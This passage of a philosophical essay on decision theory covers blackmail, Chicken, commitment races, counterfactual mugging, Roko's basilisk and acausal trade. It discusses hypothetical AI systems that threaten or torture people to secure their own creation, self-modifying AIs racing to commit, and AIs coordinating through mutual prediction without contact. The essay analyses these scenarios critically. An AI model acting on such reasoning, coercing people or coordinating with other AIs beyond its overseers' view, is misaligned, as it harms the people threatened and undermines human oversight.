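that is, if c is greater than k / (g + k). In Mechanical Blackmail, g is $1,000 and k is $1,000,000, so the blackmailer has to be more than 99.9% sure that her target will pay. If publishing the secret cost her only $100, a 9.1% chance would be enough. As Gauthier notes, a threat can be worth making even when it will probably fail, if success would bring a large gain and failure only a small loss.

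If the threatener knows that the target will refuse, c is zero. She would gain nothing from the threat and lose k, so she doesn't make it. This is the basic case for having a reputation for refusing, and it doesn't depend on FDT. A CDT agent who expects many more threats has the same reason to refuse the first one.

The argument requires that carrying out the threat would leave the blackmailer worse off. Suppose a newspaper would pay her enough for the secret that she would come out $5,000 ahead by publishing. She will then publish unless her target pays her more than that. A reputation for refusing no longer protects him, and if he were an FDT agent, he would pay $6,000 to keep a secret worth $1,000,000 to him. By Gauthier's definition this isn't a threat, since the blackmailer would gain by carrying it out.

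The threatener's estimate of c must also depend on what this particular target would do. A blackmailer might have a million possible targets whom she can't tell apart, and know only that 500 of them would refuse. If she targets everyone, she collects $999,500,000 from the payers and loses $500,000,000 by publishing the refusers' secrets, so she goes ahead. Each refuser loses $1,000,000. A single target's decision to refuse would change only that target's own loss.

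Now suppose 2,000 of the million share a decision procedure, and the blackmailer knows its output. The others all pay. If the 2,000 pay too, everyone loses $1,000. If they refuse, targeting everyone would bring the blackmailer $998,000,000 and cost her $2,000,000,000, so she targets nobody. An FDT agent who knew she was one of the 2,000 would refuse, for the same reason she cooperates with her twin. A CDT agent in the same group would pay once a letter came, because her own refusal couldn't save her.

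### Threateners who don't look first

All of these refusals depend on a threatener who looks at the target's policy before deciding what to do. Suppose instead that a program sends its letter to everyone whose secrets it finds, and publishes them unless the person pays. Its author is dead, and nobody's policy influenced her decision to write the program. Someone who refuses gets the letter as often as someone who pays, but loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so an FDT agent pays.

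If the letters all look alike, she may not be able to tell which kind of blackmailer sent hers. Suppose a fraction b of blackmailers send letters to everyone, and the rest send them to all payers and no refusers. If exactly one blackmailer finds her secret, a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser expects to lose b × $1,000,000. She should refuse only if fewer than one blackmailer in a thousand sends letters to everyone.

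A living author might also choose to send letters to everyone because she expects FDT agents to pay. Her decision to ignore predictions would then depend on a prediction. In that case, an FDT agent might do better by refusing to pay these letters too, since an author who foresaw the refusal would not have written the program. But if the author never considered how FDT agents would respond, refusing ruins the agent without having had any chance of preventing the letter.

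She therefore needs to know why the threatener has stopped responding to her. A threatener who wants to be paid has good reason to hide a calculated decision and appear stubborn. An agent who assumes that every such commitment was calculated, and refuses to pay, will sometimes lose $1,000,000 to a machine that would have made the same threat whatever she did.

### Chicken

The problem gets worse when both sides can predict each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must go straight or swerve.

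| First driver / second driver | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | $0, $0 | −$1,000, $1,000 |
| First goes straight | $1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

Each cell gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's. If a driver knows that the other will go straight, she should swerve and lose $1,000 to avoid the crash. A stubborn driver who always goes straight, without thinking about her opponent, therefore wins $1,000 from anyone who correctly predicts this and responds sensibly.

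If both drivers run the same decision procedure on the same information, they will make the same choice, so FDT recommends swerving, which is better for both than going straight. If they reason differently but each is good at predicting the other, an FDT agent has to ask how the other driver's choice would vary with her own output. She should go straight if he will predict her choice and swerve in response, but she should swerve if he has settled on going straight and expects her to give way.

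Either description might fit two drivers who predict each other, and FDT has no rule for which one the agent should put in her graph. The version of FDT that chooses policies, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, doesn't determine who should yield either. "Go straight whatever I predict" is an excellent policy against a driver who adapts, but if both drivers follow it, they crash.

Committing to going straight can also be tempting. Let d be the probability that the other driver has already committed to going straight, and suppose that otherwise he will see what she does and respond in the way that is best for him. If she is willing to swerve, he goes straight and she loses $1,000. If she commits to going straight, she expects (1 − d) × $1,000 − d × $1,000,000. Committing is better if d is below about 0.2%. Two drivers who each think it very unlikely that the other has committed will therefore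 both want to commit immediately.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a general danger for "consequentialists", by which he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care how their options came about, for instance whether someone created a bad situation to exploit them. Such an agent gives in to anyone who has already made a binding commitment, because resisting would make things worse. She therefore has a reason to commit first.

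According to *The Commitment Races problem*, agents may commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. In a game of chicken, a driver who stops to think may discover that the other has already committed, and then she has to swerve. A driver who commits immediately avoids this, but she may do so before considering whether the other driver is about to do the same. Kokotajlo worries that people may face this problem as they build advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. He called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held when he published them, but added in 2020 that he thought the problem was one of the most important to think about.

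An updateless agent can still be caught in the race, even though she can take her time. If she learns that her opponent has committed, she follows the policy that looked best before she learned it. If that policy is to go straight against anyone who tries to exploit her, she is effectively committed already. If her opponent is also updateless and began with different beliefs about who would yield, they may crash. Each policy looked best given its owner's initial beliefs, but at least one agent was badly mistaken about the other.

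People who have since worked on the problem disagree about how serious this is. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents would probably avoid such outcomes. Others doubt it, because an agent that is good at solving problems alone, or at cooperating when everyone wants the same thing, won't necessarily handle threats well. One contributor to the discussion suspects that no simple rule in the family of CDT, EDT and updateless theories would do well among many different agents who can study one another and make binding commitments, and that most people might do better there than the best simple rule.

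One proposal is to delay commitments. An agent could announce a commitment that would not bind her until a fixed period had passed, and then confirm or withdraw it depending on what others had announced. Two drivers who had both announced that they would go straight would learn of the conflict before they crashed. But they would still have to decide which of them should withdraw, so the delay could start another race over the final decision.

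Another proposal is for an agent to choose a policy that rewards others most for doing their part in an outcome she considers fair. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $1,000 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. Alice thinks an even split is fair. If Bob demands $600, she could accept with a probability of 80%, so that he expects only $480 and would have done better to ask for $500. He then has no reason to commit to a greedy demand, even if he can commit first. If he demands $600 anyway, she expects $320 instead of the $400 she could get by always accepting.

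It also works, though less well, when they honestly disagree about what is fair. If Bob believes he deserves $600 and won't take less, they reach an agreement four times out of five and get nothing the rest of the time. If each instead committed to taking at least $600, they would never agree.

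## Threats and promises from agents who may never exist

The driver and the blackmailer exist whatever the agent decides. A promise or a threat can also come from a hypothetical agent, one who doesn't exist, may never exist, or exists only in a course of events that didn't happen. Unlike the driver, who saved the traveller's life, such an agent may want payment for a favour that nobody ever did.

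### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest and reliable predictor called Omega. Omega tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking you for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, provided he predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet him again, and paying brings you nothing.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because her payment can't change how the coin landed. An EDT agent also refuses because she has already seen that it landed tails, so paying would be evidence only of a $100 loss.

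Judged before the toss, the two policies are worth

Payer: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuser: $0

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the coin toss, so she pays. She also pays under FDT, because she chooses what her decision procedure outputs when Omega asks for $100, and Omega computes that same output if the coin lands heads. Choosing "pay" gives her an even chance of $10,000. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is imperfect, as long as he predicts both payers and refusers correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

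This is a purer test of updatelessness than the earlier cases. The traveller and the sleeper have already benefited by the time they pay, and the agent who sees the bomb is the victim of a very rare mistake. Omega makes no mistake, but every payer he asks for money has gained nothing from being a payer, because only those whose coins landed heads gained.

Nesov also rules out the possibility that another version of you got the money. He stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly all parallel worlds, if any exist.

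According to LessWrong's summary of the case, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega often makes such offers. Over many tosses, payers visibly get rich. In Nesov's version, Omega makes the offer only once, and Nesov points out that the slogan "rationalists should win" could be read as advice to keep the $100.

One reader compared the case to a lottery. A company comes to your door selling a $100 ticket with an even chance of winning $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys it for you, and it loses. Two commenters thought you should pay Bob back. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and would like him to do the same again. Bob has also spent $100 on your behalf, while Omega has spent nothing.

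Another variant makes paying look much better. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the opposite result. Someone who would pay either way is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing. But paying on tails is good evidence that you would have paid on heads, so an EDT agent also has a reason to pay. The variant is closer to the twins' dilemma than to Nesov's case, where someone who sees tails and pays loses money.

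### Keeping a secret

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it. Suppose an observer who knows how she reasons then states his probability p that her card is high, and she must pay $100 × p².

If she never shows a card, p is one half and she pays $25. When she has a low card, she can show it and pay nothing, saving that $25. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and hiding it costs her $100. Her average cost is then $50 instead of $25.

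An updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden and loses $25, because the same policy would have reduced her loss if she had drawn a high card. People do something like this when they decline to answer a question even though the honest answer would be harmless, so that their silence won't reveal the answer when they do have something to hide. Unlike Alice, who plays only once, they usually expect such occasions to arise.

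### Which ignorance counts

If you knew about Omega's offer before the toss, you could sign a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if you refused Omega. Nesov excludes this by having you learn of the offer only once the coin has landed and you know the result.

An updateless agent therefore has to reason from a position she was never in, where she knows what Omega told her about the deal but not what he told her about how the coin landed. A critic can fairly ask why she should ignore the coin's result and nothing else.

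One commenter argued the point further by imagining "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability, before you meet either of them, that you will meet No-mega instead of Omega. A payer expects (1 − p) × $4,950 and a refuser expects p × $10,000. Refusing is the better policy if p is above about 33%.

An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that it has met Omega, because that meeting is another observation it doesn't update on. A better reply, which several commenters gave, is that you had no more reason to expect a No-mega than to expect a third predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay Omega. The two imaginary predictors roughly cancel out, which leaves the offer you have actually heard of.

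Other commenters made Omega's demand more extreme. Suppose he asks you to murder fifteen people, and says that had the coin landed heads, he would have explained how to build a safe superintelligent AI. One commenter cited Yudkowsky's essay on ethical injunctions, which supplies a good reason to refuse in real life, that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. But if we stipulate that you are sane and Omega is honest, an updateless agent who thought the trade worthwhile in advance would have to commit the murders.

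### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Suppose Omega looks up the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. He finds that it is odd and asks you for $100. If it had been even, he would have given $10,000 to anyone he predicted would pay. Beforehand, you considered odd and even equally likely.

The sum still comes to $4,950, but half of the calculation now depends on something mathematically impossible. If the digit is odd, it could not have been even however different the world had been, whereas the coin could have landed heads if the world had been slightly different.

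*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the 0.5 in Nesov's sum to the position of someone who is only now hearing about the problem. If that is right, the 0.5 describes your ignorance even in the coin version, because the coin had already landed. Ignorance is also enough to justify a bet made in advance, since a CDT agent who heard about the offer before anyone had looked up the digit would gladly bind herself to pay. So someone who pays after the coin has landed has no obvious reason to refuse when Omega uses a digit.

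It is harder, however, to say what the agent knew beforehand about the digit than about a fair coin. Everyone was once ignorant of how the coin would land, but whether an agent was ever ignorant of the digit depends on how fast she calculates. A computer might work it out before it finished reading the offer, while a person might never manage it.

An agent who is updateless about mathematics must choose her policy before doing the calculation that reveals the digit. She still needs to do some arithmetic to reach $4,950 and compare her policies, but if she does too much, she learns that the digit is odd and sees no point in paying. The theory doesn't specify where she should stop. *Embedded Agency* describes a related limit, that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation she might face. No reasoner with limited time can do that for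 all of mathematics.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, the LessWrong user Roko argued that an AI nobody had yet built could make an effective threat. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him and Yudkowsky at length. It is a source close to the events, but it is also the site's response to unflattering coverage elsewhere.

Roko considered an AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore "punish all potential donors" who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would donate more, making the AI more likely to exist.

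Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument, since they were best placed to simulate its reasoning. On that view, just reading the argument puts you in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile whose glance kills. Roko used the argument to conclude that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons this way, not to raise money.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that superintelligent blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about them in enough detail. Roko had reported that somebody at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years.

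The ban attracted attention, and outside websites took it as proof that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. According to LessWrong, most users rejected the argument at the time, but the ban made this hard to check.

In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that, so far as he knew, the basilisk does not work, and that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but had worried that some variant might be, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. In his original comment, though, he had written that the post might give superintelligences more of a motive to do terrible things, so outsiders had some reason to think he took the danger seriously.

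### What the threat would need

First, the AI must have some chance of existing. Let C be what the donation costs the target, D how bad the punishment would be, and q the chance that such an AI will exist and punish people who don't donate. If donating would certainly spare her, she has a reason to donate when q × D is greater than C. If C is $10,000 and D is as bad as losing $1 trillion, q only has to be greater than one in a hundred million.

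So it isn't enough to say the AI is unlikely. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous harms is vulnerable to a great many demands, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. One remedy is to limit how bad any outcome can be in their calculations.

Roko's AI also differs from an ordinary blackmailer because its existence depends partly on its targets. As one reader of LessWrong's article observed, people have to cooperate to create it. If they all refuse, it may never exist to carry out the threat.

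The target and the AI also have to know a good deal about each other. An example on LessWrong involves Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an AI that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's source code and is sure that somebody will build him, so what he would do affects her decision before he exists.

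No real person is in Alice's position. Someone who worries about Roko's AI hasn't read its code. She got her idea of it from a blog post, and she would have the same idea whether or not the real AI would punish her. Her model and the AI are therefore not like two calculators running the same computation. The AI can't make her more likely to donate by being the sort of AI that punishes, so it gains nothing from being one. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that nobody on Earth, including him, knows enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even deliberately. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it doesn't depend on which decision theory the AI or its target follows.

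Even if the target understood the AI perfectly, the threat would work only if the AI still had reason to punish her once it existed. By then she has either donated or not, and punishing her can't change that, so an AI that follows CDT won't do it, just as a CDT blackmailer wouldn't publish a secret once her target had refused.

An updateless AI might punish people if a policy of punishing had looked best in advance. But Yudkowsky points out that the AI would do even better if people believed in the punishment and it never had to punish anyone. The target therefore needs strong evidence that the AI isn't bluffing, and she has no reason to look for it, since finding it would only expose her to the threat. He also denies that an AI acting on human values would torture people, because torture and blackmail go against those values.

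The threat also has to outweigh opposing threats and promises. Some other AI might punish people for helping to create the first one, or reward everyone who ignored its threat. If the target has no evidence about which of these possibilities is more likely, they may cancel out.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because small differences in probability matter when the harm is enormous. Suppose the target gives Roko's AI a chance of one in a million and thinks its opposite is 10% less likely. If the punishment is as bad as losing $1 trillion, the difference in expected loss is $100,000, ten times the donation. The possibilities cancel only if she has no reason to favour one over the other, or if she has put a limit on how bad an outcome can be.

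### Why the traveller's reason doesn't apply

Roko's argument differs from Parfit's hitchhiker, though the same reasoning may seem to support both. Under FDT, the traveller pays because the driver abandons anyone who would refuse. But an AI that wants donations, like the blackmailer, gains nothing by threatening people who would refuse.

To compare policies, let u be the probability that an AI punishes her if her policy is to refuse, and w the probability if her policy is to obey. Under FDT she should obey only if

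(u − w) × D > C

The corresponding difference for the traveller is 98 percentage points. If an AI responds perfectly to its target's policy, u is zero, so obeying costs her $10,000 and gains her nothing.

With the earlier numbers, however, even a small u can give her a reason to obey. If w is zero, any u above one in a hundred million is enough. As in Mechanical Blackmail, FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing every threat regardless of the stakes.

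The remaining danger comes from AIs that would punish her whatever her policy towards threats. These AIs aren't trying to influence her, so the logic of blackmail gives no reason to expect them to spare donors and punish everyone else. They might just as easily punish the donors. The appeal to opposite threats therefore somewhat weakens the case for donating, even if it can't show that the possibilities cancel exactly.

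In 2010, Yudkowsky held a simpler view, that agents should accept every bargain of this kind that benefits both sides and ignore all blackmail. According to LessWrong, never giving in to blackmail does appear to be the best general policy, but no one has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, a stable set of policies under which nobody gains by threatening anyone. The site also says no one has shown that theories like FDT do give in.

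### Who commits first

The target of Roko's threat lives before the AI exists, so she can refuse before it can commit to anything. By the time the AI exists, she has already refused, and it can see that punishing her would be pointless.

The order of events matters less than it seems, though. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes "retro blackmail", in which a researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he takes the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself to refuse.

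The system should take that opportunity if the researcher can foresee it from the original code. But if the system started out following CDT, it would reason that the researcher is studying a copy, and that nothing it does now can affect what the copy would do. It would conclude that if the copy would give in, the virus is coming anyway, and it is better off being able to pay. The system might even pay up to $49 million to avoid becoming an agent who refuses.

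A system that respects logical dependence recognizes that the researcher's copy of its code will reason exactly as it does. If the system rewrites itself to refuse threats, the researcher will have foreseen this and not threatened it. Its decision to refuse protects it even though he took the code first.

The same reasoning could work in favour of Roko's AI. Suppose the target imagines the AI in detail, finds that it will punish disobedience whatever her policy on threats, and then asks how best to respond. She has treated its commitment as fixed, as if it had committed first, although it doesn't exist yet. If the commitment really doesn't depend on her policy, she should obey, just as she should pay the program that sends its letter to everyone.

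An AI might also ignore refusals because it expects people to reason in this way. It would then be in a commitment race with its target, even though it doesn't exist yet. The target might do better to refuse, as with an author who sends letters to everyone because she expects them to pay.

Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail makes sense as a way for an agent to avoid moving second. The advice only helps if ignoring blackmailers is also a good policy against those who don't care whether the agent has thought about them.

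### Trade between agents who never meet

If agents can ignore threats and still keep promises, they might benefit from partners they will never meet. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes two agents who can't interact, perhaps because one lives in the other's future or because they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. They can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each does what the other wants because it knows the other can somehow predict its behaviour.

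Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses an example to show where the profit comes from. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each cares about what happens in both places and can spend units on either person's goals. Every unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so x units spent on them in one place are worth √(2x) to him.

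If Alice and Bob each spend all 10 of their units on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Both do better if Alice spends 2 of her units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 of his on Alice's. Alice then gets 8 + 3 = 11, and Bob gets √2 from Alice's 2 units plus √7 from the 7 he keeps, or about 4.06.

| Alice / Bob | Bob gives 3 | Bob gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives 2 | 11, 4 | 8, 5.16 |
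| Alice gives nothing | 13, 2 | 10, 3.16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, Alice gets 2 more by giving nothing, and Bob also does better by giving nothing. CDT agents therefore won't trade. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that anyone else would be foolish to cooperate with them, because they wouldn't cooperate in return.

Alice has a reason to give only if she thinks her giving makes Bob sufficiently more likely to give. She gives up 2 to gain 3, so the difference has to be more than about 67 percentage points, and for Bob it has to be more than about 58. The twins needed a difference of only 0.1 points, because they stood to gain a thousand times what they gave up. Trade on more ordinary terms requires a much closer link between the two decisions.

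They also have to agree on terms without discussing them. Alice would do better if she gave 1.5 and Bob gave 3.5, and both would still gain. Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In this example, Alice would give about 1.85 and Bob about 3.15. The solution is appealing because it follows from a few plausible principles that strangers might discover independently.

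The product depends on what each side would get without a deal, so threats can again affect the outcome. If Alice could plan to hurt Bob for refusing, the solution would shift in her favour. Treutlein thinks such coercion shouldn't matter where nobody makes explicit threats, but he doesn't rule it out, since nobody explicitly bargains either. He also shows that allowing for threats can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had traded.

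### Can people trade this way?

One objection is that people can't predict partners they know nothing about. Alice might guess that someone like Bob exists, but she would have to know what he wants and how he reasons before she could treat her decision as evidence about his. Treutlein accepts this objection for trades that depend on mutual simulation, which he thinks are probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

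Doubt about whether the partner exists also reduces the gains from trade. Treutlein models two kinds of agent with equal resources, whose goals both have diminishing returns. If the value of resources grows with their square root, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that each agent assigns to the other kind existing. Halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter, because each agent offers less and expects less in return. The gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because the first few units spent on a neglected goal are then very valuable.

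LessWrong suggests that agents could sometimes infer enough about each other without contact. For example, people know that others they have never met have similar minds and problems. Two AI systems might know or guess each other's source code.

Defenders of "evidential cooperation in large worlds" rely on similarity in this way. They argue that the universe is probably vast or infinite, so it contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different goals. If you decide to give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they will give some weight to yours, even if you don't simulate them. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil argue in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* that people might do more good this way than by considering only the effects of their acts. One proposed consequence is that campaigning for your own values becomes less worthwhile, because it is evidence that distant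 agents are campaigning for theirs.

The correlation alone isn't enough for an FDT agent, and the difficulties about near-copies are greater here because she can't examine the other agents at all.

*Acausal normalcy* argues that there is another way to do without simulations. If A simulates B while B simulates A, the simulations never end. A and B can instead each write a self-validating proof about the other, as FairBot does with Löb's theorem. This avoids the regress and takes far less computation. It is a good answer to the claim that such trade is impossible in principle, but A still needs an accurate description of B to write the proof.

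Treutlein supports cooperation with a theorem. He considers sets of beliefs under which each agent's act is the best one, given what it would indicate about the others. He proves that any outcome that improves on everyone pursuing only their own goals fits some such set of beliefs. For example, giving is best for both Alice and Bob if each believes that they will either both give or both keep everything, but keeping everything is best if each believes that the other's choice is unrelated to their own. The theorem shows that trade is consistent, but not which beliefs agents who have never met ought to have.

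Treutlein describes why this is hard to settle. Alice wants to predict what Bob will do if she gives, while Bob wants to predict what Alice will do if he gives. Neither can finish predicting before starting to choose, and either might gain by committing early to how they will respond. Max Daniel, who read a draft, thought that defenders of evidential cooperation had paid this problem too little attention, and connected it with his doubts that such cooperation has practical implications for humans.

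## Whether better results make a decision theory right

Most people think it is a mistake to leave $1,000 in a box you can see into, or to pay for a favour that nobody did you. Yudkowsky and Soares reply mainly that people who choose in these ways end up with more of what they want. They argue that supporters of CDT and EDT should be as pleased as anyone to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she will do better in life. If CDT or EDT were still the correct account of rationality, its supporters would have reason to hide their textbooks from her.

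### If two-boxers are so smart

One-boxers have long used a version of this argument against two-boxers, asking why, if two-boxers are so smart, they leave with $1,000 when one-boxers leave with $1,000,000. David Lewis answered in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so taking one box would have left them with nothing. Gibbard and Harper had made a similar point in 1978, arguing that if someone who predicts behaviour well chooses to reward irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

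An EDT agent is in a weak position to repeat the taunt. She gets the million when the box is opaque, but when both boxes are transparent she takes both and usually ends up as poor as the CDT agent. To explain that, she would have to say something very like what Lewis said. An FDT agent does well in both problems, so she can make the argument consistently.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody can design a problem to reward any decision theory. For example, people who always choose the alphabetically first option would prosper if a predictor paid them and punished everyone else. We can explain away this success because we know from many other choices that alphabetical order is a bad guide. But Lewis can't assume that one-boxing is irrational, because that is what he and his opponents disagree about. Newcomb's predictor also rewards agents for the choice it predicts, regardless of how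 they reason, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

Lewis's independent reason for calling one-boxing irrational is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. His account of why he isn't rich depends on this reason, which a functional decision theorist rejects.

### An appointment with Death

A two-boxer can at least say that she got as much as her situation allowed, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which a CDT agent seems to turn down something she could have had. Their case adapts a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to find him all along.

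In the version with money, Death perfectly predicts which city the agent will be in. The agent values surviving at $1,000,000, and the ride to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options. If d is her probability that he will be in Damascus, they are worth

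Stay: (1 − d) × $1,000,000

Flee: d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she expects to stay, she also expects Death to be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but if she expects to flee, staying looks better. Joyce proposes that she let her beliefs settle where the two options look equally good, at a 50.05% probability that Death is in Damascus, and then choose between them with those odds. Death foresees the result, so she dies anyway, and about half the time she has also wasted $1,000 on fleeing.

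Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If she lets it choose her city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. But at d = 50.05%, both of her options already look worth $499,500 to her. A coin toss between them looks worth no more than either one, so she won't pay $1 for it. An FDT agent compares certain death with a 50% chance of survival and buys the coin.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has raised similar concerns about CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets such cases wrong, and that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. Still, this case is more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the agent herself believes that people who buy the coin survive half the time and that people who decline it never do. The case doesn't support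 FDT over EDT, because an EDT agent buys the coin too.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the dilemma at hand. They don't claim that it does best in every problem, since no theory could. A predictor who scans the agent's brain and fines her for following CDT is treating her unfairly, but one who leaves her box empty because he expects her to take both boxes is not.

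They admit that they can't state this precisely, and they give a difficult case, a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of the FDT agent. Suppose each player must say "heads" or "tails", and pays $100 for matching the copy. An FDT agent always matches it and pays. A CDT agent who works out what the copy will say can say the opposite and keep her money. The payoffs depend only on what players do, yet the game seems rigged against FDT.

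Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's losses with those of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself. The CDT agent always loses that game, so the comparison favors neither theory. But they don't know how to find the corresponding game in general, or whether there always is one. Heighn calls Procreation unfair to FDT as well, but without a precise definition of unfairness, it is hard to tell whether that is a principled complaint or just a way to dismiss a case that FDT agents lose.

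In another test from Adelstein, a predictor gives you $1,000,000 if he expects that you would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing otherwise. Two-boxers get rich in this test, and Adelstein thinks it is no less fair than Newcomb's problem. It is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because it rewards behaviour in a different problem.

A functional decision theorist can say more than that. If an FDT agent knew about this bonus when she faced Newcomb's problem, she would count it. With two predictors who are each right 99% of the time, her totals would be

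One box: $990,000 + $10,000 = $1,000,000

Two boxes: $11,000 + $990,000 = $1,001,000

The two predictors' incentives cancel out, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. She misses the bonus only if it depends on what she would do if she didn't know about it.

Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem doesn't specify what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT agents will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. FDT agents do best across many fair problems only on a special reading, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have tailored to FDT, and even then they don't do best in all of them. Adelstein likewise says that each theory does best by its own measure.

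The word "fair" can't settle the dispute, but we can count money without deciding what depends on an agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares propose measuring how much agents get on average when they face a dilemma repeatedly, which anyone could do by observing them. People still disagree about which agents to compare.

### Two ways to count the money

Suppose 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right about 99% of each group.

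| What they see | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Large box full | 990 get $1,000,000 each | 10 get $1,001,000 each |
| Large box empty | 10 get $1,000 each | 990 get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents in each situation, but far worse on average. Schwarz argues that the ranking therefore depends on whether we compare agents who face the same choice or also count how often they face it. He thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right test.

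The same kind of reversal can occur when comparing hospitals. One hospital may save a larger share of both its mild and its severe cases than another, yet lose a larger share of its patients overall because it admits sicker people. We would still call it the better hospital, because it didn't make its patients sick. But the predictor left most of the CDT agents' boxes empty because of how those agents decide, which is a good reason to use the overall average when comparing ways of deciding. It is less clear that an agent who already sees a full box should choose based on that average, since taking the $1,000 can't empty the box.

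Demski's stated standard is the expected utility of a policy according to the prior, meaning the agent's beliefs before she observed anything. MacAskill replied that the FDT paper never mentions this criterion, that he doesn't find it compelling, and that FDT may not even do well by it. In his counterexample, someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus, yet by her prior she should choose avocado.

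This is a good objection to judging single acts by the prior, but Demski applies the criterion to policies. Someone who doesn't yet know her tastes would pick the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like", and under that policy she eats the hummus. MacAskill's complaint that the criterion isn't compelling is harder to answer, because anyone who agrees to judge a choice by the prior, even after learning more, has already accepted updatelessness.

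### Good dispositions and good acts

Schwarz accepts that the overall average matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. If predictors will examine the agent after she builds it, its disposition will causally affect what they do, so even an engineer who follows CDT should build it to leave the $1,000 behind. For the same reason, a parent can be glad that her daughter follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that supporters of all three theories can be glad too, but those supporters are agreeing only about which disposition is good to have.

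In discussing Bomb, Adelstein and Heighn could not agree on whether having a good disposition also makes it wise to act on it. Adelstein thinks it can be good to be someone who refuses blackmail and still foolish to refuse once the letter has come.

One way to keep the two apart is what MacAskill calls "global CDT", which assesses acts, characters and rules alike by their causal effects. On this view, the best character may sometimes lead to acts that aren't the best. That isn't strange, since a habit of checking the stove before bed may be worth having even though it sends you downstairs on nights when you clearly remember turning it off.

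Global CDT doesn't match all of FDT's verdicts. If Omega tells you about the mugging only after the coin has landed tails, a disposition to pay can no longer benefit you, so global CDT recommends neither paying nor being disposed to pay.

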